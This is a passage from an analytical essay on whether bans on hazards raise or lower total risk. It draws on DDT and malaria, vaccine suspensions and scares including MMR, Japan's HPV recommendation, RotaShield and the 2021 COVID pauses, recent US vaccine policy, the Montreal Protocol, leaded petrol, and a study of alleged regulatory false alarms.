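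The National, a UAE newspaper, reported that some researchers blame Sri Lanka's lost decades on the decision to stop using DDT. They are right that ending the spraying in 1963 was a disastrous mistake, but that is a reason to keep a working programme going, whichever insecticide it uses. The country eventually eliminated malaria without DDT, using newer insecticides, treated bed nets and mobile clinics. It recorded its last locally caught case in October 2012.

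### South Africa switched in 1996

South Africa began spraying DDT against malaria in 1946. It banned DDT on farms in 1974 but kept spraying houses with it until 1996, when it replaced DDT with pyrethroids, a newer, more expensive class of insecticides. According to Kapp's 2004 WHO news report, *New international convention allows use of DDT for malaria control*, the government switched under pressure from environmentalists.

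*SA's necessary evil* (2002), a polemical Mail & Guardian article in favour of DDT, names the Poison Working Group as the leader of the campaign against it. The group was a coalition of agrochemical companies and a wildlife charity, the Endangered Wildlife Trust. It resembles the alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, since the companies could profit from the more expensive substitutes, but the article offers no proof that profit was their motive. People whose houses were sprayed also disliked DDT because it left white smears on the walls and encouraged bed bugs.

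| Year | Insecticide sprayed in houses | Reported malaria cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | DDT, then pyrethroids | about 11,000 |
| 1997 | Pyrethroids | about 22,000 |
| 2000 | Pyrethroids, then DDT again in high-risk areas | 64,622 |
| 2003 | DDT in high-risk areas | 8,016 |
| 2006–07 | DDT in high-risk areas | 5,596 |

Officials at first dismissed the rise as a temporary effect of rainfall. Then Keith Hargreaves, an entomologist at a malaria control centre in KwaZulu-Natal, the worst-hit province, collected mosquitoes there. He and colleagues in Johannesburg identified *Anopheles funestus*, an especially efficient carrier of malaria that DDT had all but wiped out in South Africa in the 1950s. It had apparently come from Mozambique. It was resistant to pyrethroids, and of the insecticides the researchers tried, only DDT worked. Spraying with DDT resumed in May 2000.

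The World's *Malaria*, a report on South Africa's programme, attributes the epidemic to the failure of pyrethroids, parasites resistant to the usual drugs, and heavy rain after several years of drought. Rain creates more places for mosquitoes to breed, and patients whose drugs don't work stay infectious for longer. But neither explains why a mosquito species that had almost vanished for forty years came back soon after DDT spraying stopped. Based on the evidence from the mosquitoes, the switch from DDT to pyrethroids is a likely main cause of the epidemic, with rain and drug resistance making it worse.

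The recovery is harder to explain because, as DDT returned, the government also introduced artemisinin-based combination therapy, a more effective drug treatment. Cases fell by 88 percent between 2000 and 2003, and Rajendra Maharaj, a scientist with the national malaria programme, credited DDT. The drugs must have caused some of the decline, but national totals can't show how much. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare places that adopted the measures at different times.

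South Africa's switch from DDT to pyrethroids probably raised net risk, so it fits the theory better than the rest of the DDT story, though not completely. No single frightening event came before the switch, and the government gave in to a long campaign rather than a sudden panic. It also expected pyrethroids to work, and the mistake became clear only when resistant mosquitoes arrived. A more cautious government might have tried pyrethroids in a few districts first, or tested mosquitoes across the border.

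The death toll was also far below millions. In 2000, the worst year, 458 people died of malaria in South Africa, compared with 37 in 2006–07.

South Africa was able to reverse its decision in a few years, unlike Germany after it closed its reactors, because India and China still made DDT and the health department found stocks around the world. The Poison Working Group accepted the return of DDT under strict controls, and its chairman, Gerhard Verdoorn, later admitted that "we were so green we were stupid."

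### The treaty that nearly banned it

While South Africa was bringing DDT back, governments were negotiating what became the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on chemicals that last for years in the environment and build up in animals and people. Negotiators met in Johannesburg in December 2000 to finish it, and one proposal was to ban DDT completely, which could have cut off the supply.

*Doctoring malaria, badly* (Attaran, Maharaj and Liroff, 2000) set out both sides that week. Amir Attaran, a malaria and law specialist at Harvard, and Maharaj, then a South African health official, opposed the ban. They wrote that 260 environmental groups, including Greenpeace and the World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF), had joined a campaign to eliminate DDT, even though spraying houses released little of it outdoors. Richard Liroff, who ran WWF's work on alternatives to DDT, replied that elimination should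 go slowly and that the treaty raised questions of fairness between countries. So at least one leading member of the campaign didn't want house spraying to end immediately.

WHO helped lobby for an exemption, and malarial countries got one. Under the Stockholm Convention's *Annex B*, a country may make or use DDT to control insects that carry disease if it meets a few conditions:

- It must notify the treaty's secretariat, which adds it to a public register. A country that suddenly needs DDT can join straight away.
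- It must follow WHO's guidelines, and use DDT only where it has no "locally safe, effective and affordable alternatives".
- It must report every three years on how much it uses and why.

Member governments must also review, at least every three years, whether anyone still needs DDT.

The treaty came into force in 2004, and DDT use in Africa south of the Sahara kept rising until 2009. *Global trends in the production and use of DDT* (van den Berg, Manuweera and Konradsen, 2017) found that India used 84 percent of the world's DDT between 2001 and 2014. Eritrea, Ethiopia and Swaziland had never stopped spraying it, according to Kapp. After seeing what happened in South Africa, several other southern African countries returned to DDT when they too found mosquitoes resistant to pyrethroids.

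### Pressure without a ban

Defenders of DDT make a better argument than the popular story when they say rich countries could discourage poor countries from spraying through money, trade and disapproval, without a legal ban.

The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. In 2002 a senior Mozambican health official, Avertino Barreto, said that WHO had told his country it did not promote DDT and that users must phase it out. This seems inconsistent with WHO's support for the exemption two years earlier, though different officials may have given different advice. The Mail & Guardian also reported that an American tobacco company had warned Zimbabwean farmers in the early 1990s that the United States might stop buying their crop if Zimbabwe kept using DDT against malaria. In Uganda, a High Court order stopped DDT spraying in 2008 after one season in two districts, and the country did not resume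 it after the order was lifted.

Donor pressure can't easily explain the South African case, because South Africa paid for its own malaria programme. Mozambique wasn't kept from using DDT for long. It used none from 2001 to 2004, then 366 tonnes in 2005, the year it joined the treaty.

Some countries banned DDT for public health as well as farming. Of the 108 countries that had reported to the treaty's secretariat by 2014, 73 prohibited its use in public health. Many of these presumably have little or no malaria, so the figure doesn't show how many people went without protection. Pressure to stop using DDT may well have led to deaths in a few countries, but nobody has shown that it caused millions.

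### Who blamed Carson

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how free-market writers and think tanks, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute, spread the claim that Carson was responsible for millions of malaria deaths. Oreskes and Conway think these critics wanted to weaken the case for regulation in general by making one of its best-known successes look like a disaster.

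The claim that the DDT ban killed tens of millions of people is politically useful, which doesn't make it false, but its arithmetic is poor. Attaran and Maharaj wrote in 2000 that malaria was killing around a million children a year in Africa, so blaming the ban for every death since 1972 gives a total in the tens of millions. That total would be correct only if DDT could have prevented all those deaths and the ban had stopped every country from using it. Most of the deaths were in Africa, which had never had a continent-wide spraying campaign for a ban to interrupt.

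Some defenders of DDT made a narrower case. Richard Tren, who directed the campaign group Africa Fighting Malaria, agreed that relying on spraying alone to eradicate malaria had been folly. He blamed Western planners for ignoring what poor countries could afford, and accused them of repeating the mistake with the treaty. He thought the treaty would benefit companies selling expensive substitutes. South Africa's experience supports his point about substitutes, but the exemption addressed much of his objection to the treaty.

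### The last users

Global use of DDT against disease fell from 6,170 tonnes in 2008 to 369 tonnes in 2023, according to *DDT*, a 2025 review by van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues. Only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe still used it in 2023, and India planned to stop in April 2025 but keep making it for export.

Insects' resistance to DDT ended much of the use that campaigners had hoped a ban would end. Ethiopia switched to another insecticide in 2009 because its main malaria mosquito had become resistant to DDT. For the same reason, India stopped using DDT in 2016 against sandflies, which spread another parasitic disease. Substitutes have also improved. Before 2017 WHO had approved only two classes of insecticide for house spraying under its current system, and it has since added several more.

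People who want to finish the phase-out also point to the risks of house spraying. WHO found that in some places unborn children, breastfed babies and spray workers were exposed to more DDT than it considered safe. Christiaan de Jager of the University of Pretoria found lower semen quality in young South African men with long-term exposure, but he asked for more research on alternatives rather than an immediate ban. These findings weaken Attaran and Maharaj's claim that there was no evidence of harm from house spraying, but they don't show that spraying does more harm than malaria where no good substitute is available.

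The main argument for keeping DDT is now its price. The newest insecticides cost two to four times as much, which adds about 16 to 24 percent to the total cost of protecting each person, or roughly $1 to $1.50 a year. If a programme that sprayed only DDT switched to them with the same budget, it would protect 14 to 20 percent fewer people. Some of the people no longer covered might get bed nets, which are often cheaper, but others would go without protection.

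Donors could remove this countervailing risk by paying the difference, but money for malaria is short. Countries and donors spent $4 billion in 2023, less than half of what WHO's targets required, and the United States cut its aid in 2025. South Africa says it will give up DDT when it can afford to. Zimbabwe, which used an average of 158 tonnes a year between 2018 and 2023, wants to keep it as a last resort. India, the only country that still makes DDT, needs to know how long to keep its factory open for them.

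## Vaccines: refusal by families and suspension by officials

When families refuse or delay a vaccine, health workers call it vaccine hesitancy. A government can suspend a vaccine, take it off the market or stop recommending it, and any of these can work as a ban even if clinics still have doses.

Refusing a vaccine and suspending one both tend to be all-or-nothing decisions. A factory can cut its workers' exposure to asbestos a little at a time, but a child either gets the injection or doesn't, so a tiny or imaginary risk can be enough to prevent vaccination. Germany replaced its reactors partly with coal, and South Africa replaced DDT with another insecticide, but a child who misses a vaccine usually gets nothing in its place, so nearly all the harm comes from going without it.

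### The MMR scare in Britain

Britain introduced the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) in 1988, and by the early 1990s more than 90 percent of two-year-olds had received it. In 1998 the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a report on 12 children that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that Wakefield had carefully selected the children, and that lawyers for parents who were suing vaccine makers had paid for some of the research. Ten co-authors disowned the paper in 2004, and *The Lancet*, which had published it, retracted it in 2010. Large studies, including a Danish one of 657,461 children, have found no link.

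The British government never suspended MMR and moved quickly to reassure parents. National coverage still fell below 80 percent, according to *Measles resurgence in England*, and *Parents' champions vs. vested interests* gives a low of 58 percent in some areas. *The influence of maternal mental illness on vaccination uptake in children*, a study of British families, found a smaller drop, from 93 percent in 1993–1998 to 87 percent in 1999–2004. The figures from the three papers may not conflict, because a six-year average is higher than coverage in the worst years.

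Local news coverage offers some evidence that publicity drove the fall. The *South Wales Evening Post* ran a three-month campaign questioning MMR, and uptake in the area it served dropped significantly compared with the local average, according to *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks*. The vaccine was no more dangerous there than in the rest of Wales, so a difference in its risk can't explain the drop.

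Measles spreads so easily that even a modest fall in vaccination can bring it back. Suppose one infected person would infect 12 others if nobody were immune, the low end of the usual estimates. Two doses of the vaccine are 97 percent effective, according to the US public health agency, CDC (2026). If 95 percent of people have had both doses, about 7.9 percent can still catch measles, so each case infects 0.94 others on average and an outbreak dies out. At 92.5 percent coverage, each case infects 1.2 others and the outbreak grows. At 80 percent, each case infects 2.7 others. So a refusal also endangers other people's children, including babies too young for their first dose.

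The harm took years to appear. England had several outbreaks between 2000 and 2013, mostly among children who had missed the vaccine during the scare. Cases rose steeply in 2013 among adolescents who should have had it between 1998 and 2003. A catch-up campaign for 10- to 16-year-olds then helped stop the spread. Families could therefore still undo much of the damage ten or more years later, except for children who had already fallen ill.

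This case involved the alarm and harm described by the fear theory, but no ban. Official reassurance had limited effect because many parents didn't believe the health department, much as people near a waste site may disregard the official estimate of their risk.

### Japan stops recommending the HPV vaccine

Some types of human papillomavirus (HPV), a common sexually transmitted virus, cause cervical cancer, which kills nearly 3,000 women a year in Japan. In April 2013 the country added HPV vaccines to its national programme for girls aged 12 to 16. The media then reported cases of girls with chronic pain and trouble walking after the injection, and in June the health ministry stopped actively recommending it. *Japan’s Ongoing Crisis on HPV Vaccination* calls the reports unfounded and sensational. Coverage fell below 1 percent, from above 70 percent among girls who had qualified for an earlier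 free scheme.

The ministry had not banned the vaccine, and girls could still get it free. But parents who had seen the news and learned that the government no longer recommended the shot had little reason to ask for it. In late 2021 the ministry decided to restore the recommendation, which had been suspended for almost nine years by the time the change took effect. Any official who restored it sooner would have risked being blamed if another girl became sick, but nobody could trace a cancer in 2045 to a decision made in 2013.

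In 2020 Kate Simms and colleagues estimated how many women would die as a result. They used a computer model, Policy1-Cervix, that simulates the spread of HPV, its progression to cancer, and the effects of vaccination, screening and treatment. They compared the vaccination rates Japan had from 2013 to 2019 with a scenario in which coverage stayed at about 70 percent. They estimated that the lower rates would lead to 24,600 to 27,300 extra cancers and 5,000 to 5,700 extra deaths over the lifetimes of women born between 1994 and 2007.

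Most of the older women in that group had the vaccine before the scare, so *Potential for cervical cancer incidence and death resulting from Japan’s current policy* assigns the harm to the eight birth years from 2000 to 2007, or about 600 to 700 deaths for each birth year. The paper also makes its own, simpler estimate, which assumes that a woman's cancer risk is proportional to her risk of catching HPV and calculates the HPV risk from how many young women have sex without having had the vaccine. This estimate is slightly higher.

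For the suspension to lower net risk, the vaccine would have had to kill or seriously disable girls at roughly the rates at which it would prevent deaths and cancers. Japan had roughly 550,000 newborn girls a year in that period, so 70 percent coverage means about 385,000 vaccinated girls in each birth year. On the Simms figures, the vaccine would prevent one death for about every 600 of them and one cancer for about every 120. Harm that common would have been hard to miss among the many girls who had already had the vaccine.

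The modelled deaths are decades away, and better screening, better treatment or late vaccination could prevent some of them. However, *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void* reports that a catch-up programme has had limited success, partly because confidence in the vaccine remains much lower in Japan than elsewhere. Early signs fit the model. Women from the suspension years have rising rates of infection with HPV types 16 and 18, two of the most dangerous, and more abnormal results when they attend screening at 20 and 21.

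It is hard to tell how much of the harm to blame on the ministry. Simms and colleagues compared what happened with a scenario in which nothing had gone wrong in Japan, but the news stories would have frightened some parents whatever officials did. Coverage fell by more than ten percentage points in Britain, where the government stood by MMR, and by about seventy in Japan, where the government suspended its active recommendation of the HPV vaccine. The cases also differ because MMR was an established vaccine and HPV vaccination had barely begun. Still, if a firm recommendation had kept Japan's coverage at even 35 percent, half its earlier level, the suspension would account for very roughly half of the modelled deaths.

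### RotaShield and the children it never reached

Researchers have not been able to confirm the danger feared in the HPV scare, but RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, did carry a real one. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children, and the FDA approved the vaccine in August 1998. Its trials were too small to measure the risk of intussusception, in which one section of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. But a few cases had turned up, so the label mentioned the condition and officials watched for more. By July 1999 they had 15 reports and suspended vaccination. A national study then confirmed a raised risk from 3 to 14 days after a dose, as *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* describes, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield that October.

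The vaccine caused about 1 or 2 extra bowel obstructions for every 10,000 babies who received it, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*. According to *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, withdrawing it was prudent in the United States because rotavirus killed only 20 to 60 American children a year.

RotaShield might have prevented more deaths than it caused. If all of the roughly 4 million American babies born each year had taken it, 400 to 800 would have had a bowel obstruction. If 1 in 100 of those babies died, there would have been 4 to 8 deaths. The vaccine prevented about 80 percent of severe rotavirus illness, so it might have saved 16 to 48 children. The case for withdrawal therefore has to rest on something other than the number of deaths, such as the wrong of sending healthy babies to surgery, or the loss of trust in other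 vaccines if parents learned that doctors had known of the risk.

In poor countries, the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed its risks. Rotavirus was killing between 352,000 and 592,000 children a year worldwide, most of them in low-income countries. The American decision, though based on American data, worked as a ban everywhere. *Epidemiology of intussusception in sub-Saharan Africa* notes that only the United States had introduced RotaShield. No other government had to ban it, but a health minister elsewhere would have had to ask parents to accept a vaccine that Americans had rejected for their own children, and the company had stopped selling it.

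The later modeling study *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* covers 135 low- and middle-income countries and the safer vaccines now in use, which cause about one extra obstruction per 46,000 children. It estimates that these vaccines would prevent 74,000 deaths from rotavirus and cause 201 from obstructions. RotaShield's risk of 1 or 2 in 10,000 is about five to nine times as high. With everything else equal, it would have caused roughly 900 to 1,850 deaths and saved at least 40 children for each one it killed.

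*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* adds that the failure to test and use RotaShield in poor countries may have led to millions of deaths over a decade. That is probably too high. Rotavirus deaths of around 470,000 a year add up to 4.7 million over ten years. A vaccine that reached half the children from the first day and prevented half the deaths among them would have saved about 1.2 million lives. No vaccine reaches half the world's poor children on its first day, so an estimate in the hundreds of thousands is easier to defend.

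Regulators treated the next rotavirus vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, differently. Their makers tested each on more than 60,000 infants, and wider use later revealed 1 to 6 extra obstructions per 100,000 infants, though data from seven African countries showed no significant increase. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that health authorities kept recommending both because the benefits were larger than the risk. They did not require proof that the new vaccines were perfectly safe, but RotaShield never got the same weighing of benefits against risks outside the United States.

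### Two short pauses in 2021

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments paused vaccines again, but for days instead of years. In March 2021 several European countries stopped giving the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of blood clots. Seventeen members of the European Union had suspended it by March 16, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Two days later the European Medicines Agency declared the vaccine safe and said its benefits outweighed the risks.

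Most countries resumed using the vaccine, though Denmark dropped it entirely. Several restricted it to older people, because the dangerous clots seemed to affect mainly younger people, who were also least likely to die of COVID-19. France limited it to people aged 55 and over and Germany to those aged 60 and over. Britain, which had not paused, offered people under 30 a different vaccine.

The United States began a similar pause on April 13, 2021, when federal agencies recommended that doctors stop using the Johnson & Johnson vaccine because of six reports of a rare clot in the brain. Ten days later they lifted the pause for all adults and added a warning, aimed especially at women under 50.

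Pausing a vaccine prevents deaths from clots only if officials learn something that changes who gets the vaccine or how doctors treat the side effect. Otherwise, the same people face the same risk a week later. Suppose 700,000 older people wait an extra week, and COVID-19 kills 1 in 200,000 unprotected people each day. About 25 people would die during the wait. If the vaccine causes a fatal clot in 1 person in 500,000, vaccinating the whole group would cause one or two deaths.

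Now suppose the 700,000 are in their twenties, and the disease kills only 1 in 20 million of them a day. Each week of waiting adds about 0.25 expected deaths, so waiting for another vaccine is safer for them if it arrives within about five weeks. This leaves out the people they might infect. An age limit can therefore do better than either a full suspension or carrying on as before. In March 2021 a government could have paused the vaccine for young people and kept giving it to older people, though it would have had to act on a few dozen reports.

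### Does a pause protect trust or confirm fear?

Officials who pause a vaccine often argue that people will trust a safety system if they can see it react. Critics answer that a suspension makes worried people think their fears were justified. Jain and Lorgelly (2022) note in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* that many people warned in March 2021 that the pause could damage confidence at a critical moment.

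Vaccine hesitancy rose after the AstraZeneca suspension, as the critics said it would, but the effect mostly faded after about a week. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* found that hesitancy had shown no significant trend before the suspension and rose by 4 percentage points in the week after it. The study measured what people said about vaccination, and some who hesitated that week may still have been vaccinated.

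American surveys about the Johnson & Johnson pause gave mixed results. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* reports that 66 percent of respondents had heard of the pause, and 44 percent of those could name blood clots as the reason without a prompt. Reactions depended on how much people trusted the health authorities. Those who were put off by the pause were less inclined to take any COVID-19 vaccine, so it may have given some of them one more reason for a decision they had already made. The researchers concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination.

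One of their findings can't show whether the pause did harm or good. The share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant rose before and during the pause, then levelled off. But willing people were getting vaccinated and leaving this group throughout, which would raise the hesitant share even if nobody changed their mind.

RotaShield gives some support to the officials' argument, since *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* concludes that its withdrawal did not damage doctors' trust in vaccine safety measures. Japan is the strongest case for the critics, but it differs from the 2021 pauses. Those ended within days or weeks, officials named a specific medical condition, and most people could get another vaccine. Japanese parents heard that the government had stepped back, and then for years heard little to change their minds.

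We can't tell from these cases which difference mattered most. COVID-19 was killing people that month, while cervical cancer was decades away for a 12-year-old, which alone might explain why Europeans returned to vaccination so much faster. People's existing trust in their government also seems to affect how they react to a pause at least as much as the pause affects their trust. A trusted government can probably pause vaccination briefly without losing much trust, while one that people already doubt may lose some whether or not it pauses.

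### Measles and vaccine policy in the United States

Measles has returned to the United States on a scale not seen for decades. The CDC's page lists yearly totals up to 2025, and Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) gives the CDC's latest count.

| Year | Confirmed US measles cases |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,274 |
| 2022 | 121 |
| 2023 | 59 |
| 2024 | 285 |
| 2025 | 2,289 |
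| 2026, to December 3 | 6,943 |

The 2026 total is the highest since 1991. About 97 percent of the patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status, 775 were hospitalized, and the CDC has confirmed 12 deaths, up from three in 2025. The true death toll is probably higher. In late November, when the CDC's count was nine, state records suggested at least 14, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC reports nine measles-related deaths in 2026* (2026). On November 17 the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the measles elimination status of the United States, Mexico and Bolivia because one strain had circulated continuously in each for at least 12 months.

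Federal vaccine policy changed sharply in the same two years. In May 2025 the government stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. On June 9 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, and his new appointees voted to weaken several recommendations, including the one for a hepatitis B dose at birth. In January 2026 the CDC revised the whole childhood schedule without consulting even the new committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026*.

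Medical associations sued. On March 16 a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the new schedule and suspended the committee's votes and 13 of Kennedy's appointments. The government appealed in April, and the case was still in court in October.

President Trump then signed an order on August 10 that bypassed the committee. It recognizes vaccines against 11 diseases for all children. For others, such as the rotavirus and hepatitis B vaccines, it limits the recommendation to high-risk groups or leaves the decision to parents and doctors. It also advises states to reconsider their school vaccine requirements. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) predicts no immediate or sweeping effect, because courts blocked similar steps and states are increasingly setting their own policies.

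The measles cases are mostly due to a fall in vaccination that came before these changes. Coverage among children starting kindergarten fell from 95.2 percent in 2019–20 to 92.5 percent in 2024–25, which left about 286,000 of them at risk. HealthDay's *Measles cases set 35-year US record with months to go in 2026* (2026) reports that around half of the year's patients so far were aged 5 to 19, which an expert it quotes sees as a sign of years of undervaccination in some communities. The measles vaccine also remains on the list of vaccines for every child. Kennedy's and Trump's statements may have put off parents since, but measuring that will require coverage figures for later school years.

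Fear of vaccine harm partly explains the August order. When Trump signed it, he said of the three MMR components that "together, there could be a possibility they're quite lethal" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Adds Flexibility to Childhood Vaccine Schedule in Attempt to Combat Autism*). Wakefield, too, had suggested that separate doses might be safer than the combined one. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs order shrinking childhood vaccination schedule* traces the order to the hypothesis that the number of vaccines is causing autism rates to rise.

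But no new event had alarmed the public about MMR. The Associated Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order Calling for Spacing Out Childhood Vaccines* (2026) describes spacing out shots as a longtime belief of Trump's. A government that mainly feared the combined vaccine would presumably restrict it, but the order guarantees that it will stay available.

Distrust and ideology fit the record better than dread does. Kennedy removed all 17 expert advisers at once, which suggests he distrusted their judgment. The White House's order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), justifies the changes by comparing the United States with other rich countries that recommend fewer vaccines, and by appealing to parental authority and religious freedom. It tells the attorney general to support legal challenges to state vaccination rules that conflict with those rights.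 Dread can't explain that instruction, because a state's school requirement doesn't make a vaccine more dangerous, and the instruction applies to every childhood vaccine whatever its safety record.

According to the health department's assessment, most of the countries used for comparison keep vaccination rates high through trust and education instead of mandates, so a shorter list need not be reckless. But in a country with falling coverage and a measles epidemic, officials have to show that parents will keep vaccinating without the requirements, and the order includes no estimate of how many would stop.

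Splitting MMR has the same weakness. The order recommends three single-disease shots once they are available in the United States, preferably at separate visits. Giving two doses of each would then take six appointments instead of two. If families kept 97 percent of appointments and missed the rest at random, about 94 percent of children would complete two visits and 83 percent would complete six. In practice the same families tend to miss several appointments, so the gap would be smaller. Measles protection would also suffer less if that shot came first. For now the order keeps the combined vaccine available, and the harm depends on how many parents wait for separate shots that are not yet sold in the United States.

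## Bans that lowered total risk, and how often bans backfire

Most of the bans examined so far are well known because people think they went wrong, but two of the largest bans of the past fifty years went well. Governments ended most production of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and they took the lead out of petrol. In both cases the substitutes did much less harm than what they replaced.

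### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that companies once used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and cleaning fluids. They don't burn and are barely toxic, so they replaced more dangerous gases, such as ammonia, in refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

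The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a serious loss of ozone. Wiener (2014) cites the early action against CFCs as a good combination of precaution and evidence. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The "ozone hole" alarmed people around the world, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs.

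The treaty first required rich countries only to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Governments kept meeting as evidence of harm grew and substitutes improved, and in 1992 they agreed that rich countries would stop production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Because the ban began as a partial limit, companies had years to test replacements, and the deadline gave them a reason to pay for that work.

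Governments could also apply for exemptions for essential uses, which had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, and have no acceptable alternative. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers that used a CFC to spray the medicine. An immediate ban would have left some patients without treatment, so companies kept making CFC inhalers while they developed new ones. In the United States, the most common type stayed on sale until the end of 2008. The ban still burdened American patients, who lost their cheap generic inhalers because the new ones were patented.

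The first substitutes were HCFCs, which also destroy ozone, but much less of it. HFCs came next. They contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Wiener lists this sequence, from CFCs to HCFCs to HFCs to climate change, as a risk tradeoff. The ban still succeeded overall, since CFCs trap even more heat, kilogram for kilogram, than the HFCs that most often replaced them. In 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, governments added HFCs to the treaty and agreed to cut them by more than 80 percent over about thirty years. They could correct the side effect because the treaty already had regular meetings, scientific panels and a procedure for adding chemicals.

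Cheating was a manageable problem, partly because only a few companies made CFCs and the treaty barred its members from trading them with countries that hadn't joined. Smugglers still brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s. Scientists can measure the total amount of a CFC in the air, so they can detect new emissions even if they can't see the factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

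The scientists who assess the ozone layer for the United Nations expect it to recover over most of the world by around the middle of this century, and later over Antarctica.

### Leaded petrol

In the 1920s companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to stop it from igniting too early in engines. In 1924 several workers who handled the compound in New Jersey became delirious and died. US sales stopped for a time but resumed in 1926, after a committee of experts found no good reason for a ban. The mistake here was to dismiss a justified alarm, and people breathed lead from car exhausts for another half-century.

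The United States began removing lead from petrol partly because of rules about other pollutants. Most new cars from 1975 had catalytic converters to meet limits on exhaust fumes. Lead ruins these converters, so the EPA required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. The agency also reduced the lead allowed in leaded petrol in steps, and for several years it let refineries trade their allowances, so those that could remove lead cheaply went first. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars.

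Refineries replaced the lead by processing petrol more intensively and adding other ingredients, some of which were also dangerous. Benzene, which occurs in petrol, causes cancer, and regulators later limited it. The additive MTBE leaked from storage tanks into groundwater, and several American states banned it.

The gains were much larger. US national health surveys found that average blood lead levels fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Lead was also disappearing from food cans and new house paint, so removing it from petrol was not the only cause. But in the first four years of that period the average fell by more than a third, closely following the decline in the lead that refineries used. Lead damages children's brains, and even low blood levels are associated with lower scores on intelligence tests.

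Some drivers evaded the rules by putting leaded petrol, which was cheaper, in cars that needed unleaded, even though unleaded pumps had narrower nozzles to prevent this. The leaded petrol ruined the cars' catalytic converters. The problem shrank as leaded petrol became harder to find. The ban did not cover small piston-engined aircraft, and many still burn leaded fuel.

### Why these bans worked

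The substitutes were safer, though not harmless. An extra tonne of HFC or MTBE did much less damage than the CFC or lead it replaced. This condition matters most, and Germany's reactor closures, South Africa's switch from DDT and Japan's HPV suspension did not meet it.

Few people evaded the bans for long. Suppose a product kills 20 people a year, and its legal substitute would kill 5 if everyone switched. A ban that everyone obeyed would save 15 lives a year. But if a fifth of the users bought a smuggled version four times as dangerous, the smuggled product would kill 16 people and the legal substitute 4, so the ban would save nobody. Smuggling is easier to control when a few large factories make the product than when anyone can make it at home.

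A CFC molecule also does the same damage to the ozone layer whether it came from a spray can or a refrigerator, so governments had no safe use to exempt. When the harm comes mainly from some uses, as it did with DDT on farms, a government can ban those and allow the rest.

These conditions come from only two successes, and they are easier to recognize afterwards. In 1987 nobody could be sure that HFCs would work in every refrigerator. The phased schedules probably helped because they let governments act before the conditions were fully met. If a substitute had proved dangerous halfway through, part of the old supply would still have been available. Shutting eight reactors in a week leaves no time to find such problems with the replacement.

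The ozone hole was frightening, distant and invisible, and it involved cancer, so it had nearly every quality that makes people dread a danger. The ban that followed succeeded despite the alarm.

### How often was the alarm false?

Critics of environmental rules often argue that governments regulate dangers that turn out not to exist. To test this, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 alleged false alarms in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The people making these allegations were usually criticizing the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act against a suspected danger before they have proof.

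*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, describes the method. The researchers searched the literature and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. For each case they looked first for the conclusions of international expert panels, then national reviews, then journal articles. A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if a government had taken measures against the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (a probability of at least 67 percent) that the risk didn't exist.

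The chapter lists their verdict on every case, and the totals are as follows.

| Verdict | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No government regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The measure created or threatened another risk | 6 | Alar |
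| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were an American vaccination campaign against swine flu, the slow approval of food irradiation, and a government decision to have farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because a plant disease might return.

The list came mostly from a few books by critics of regulation, so it should have contained many false alarms. But the critics had included real hazards, such as ozone depletion, global warming, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some industries, to protect their products, deliberately accuse governments of overreacting.

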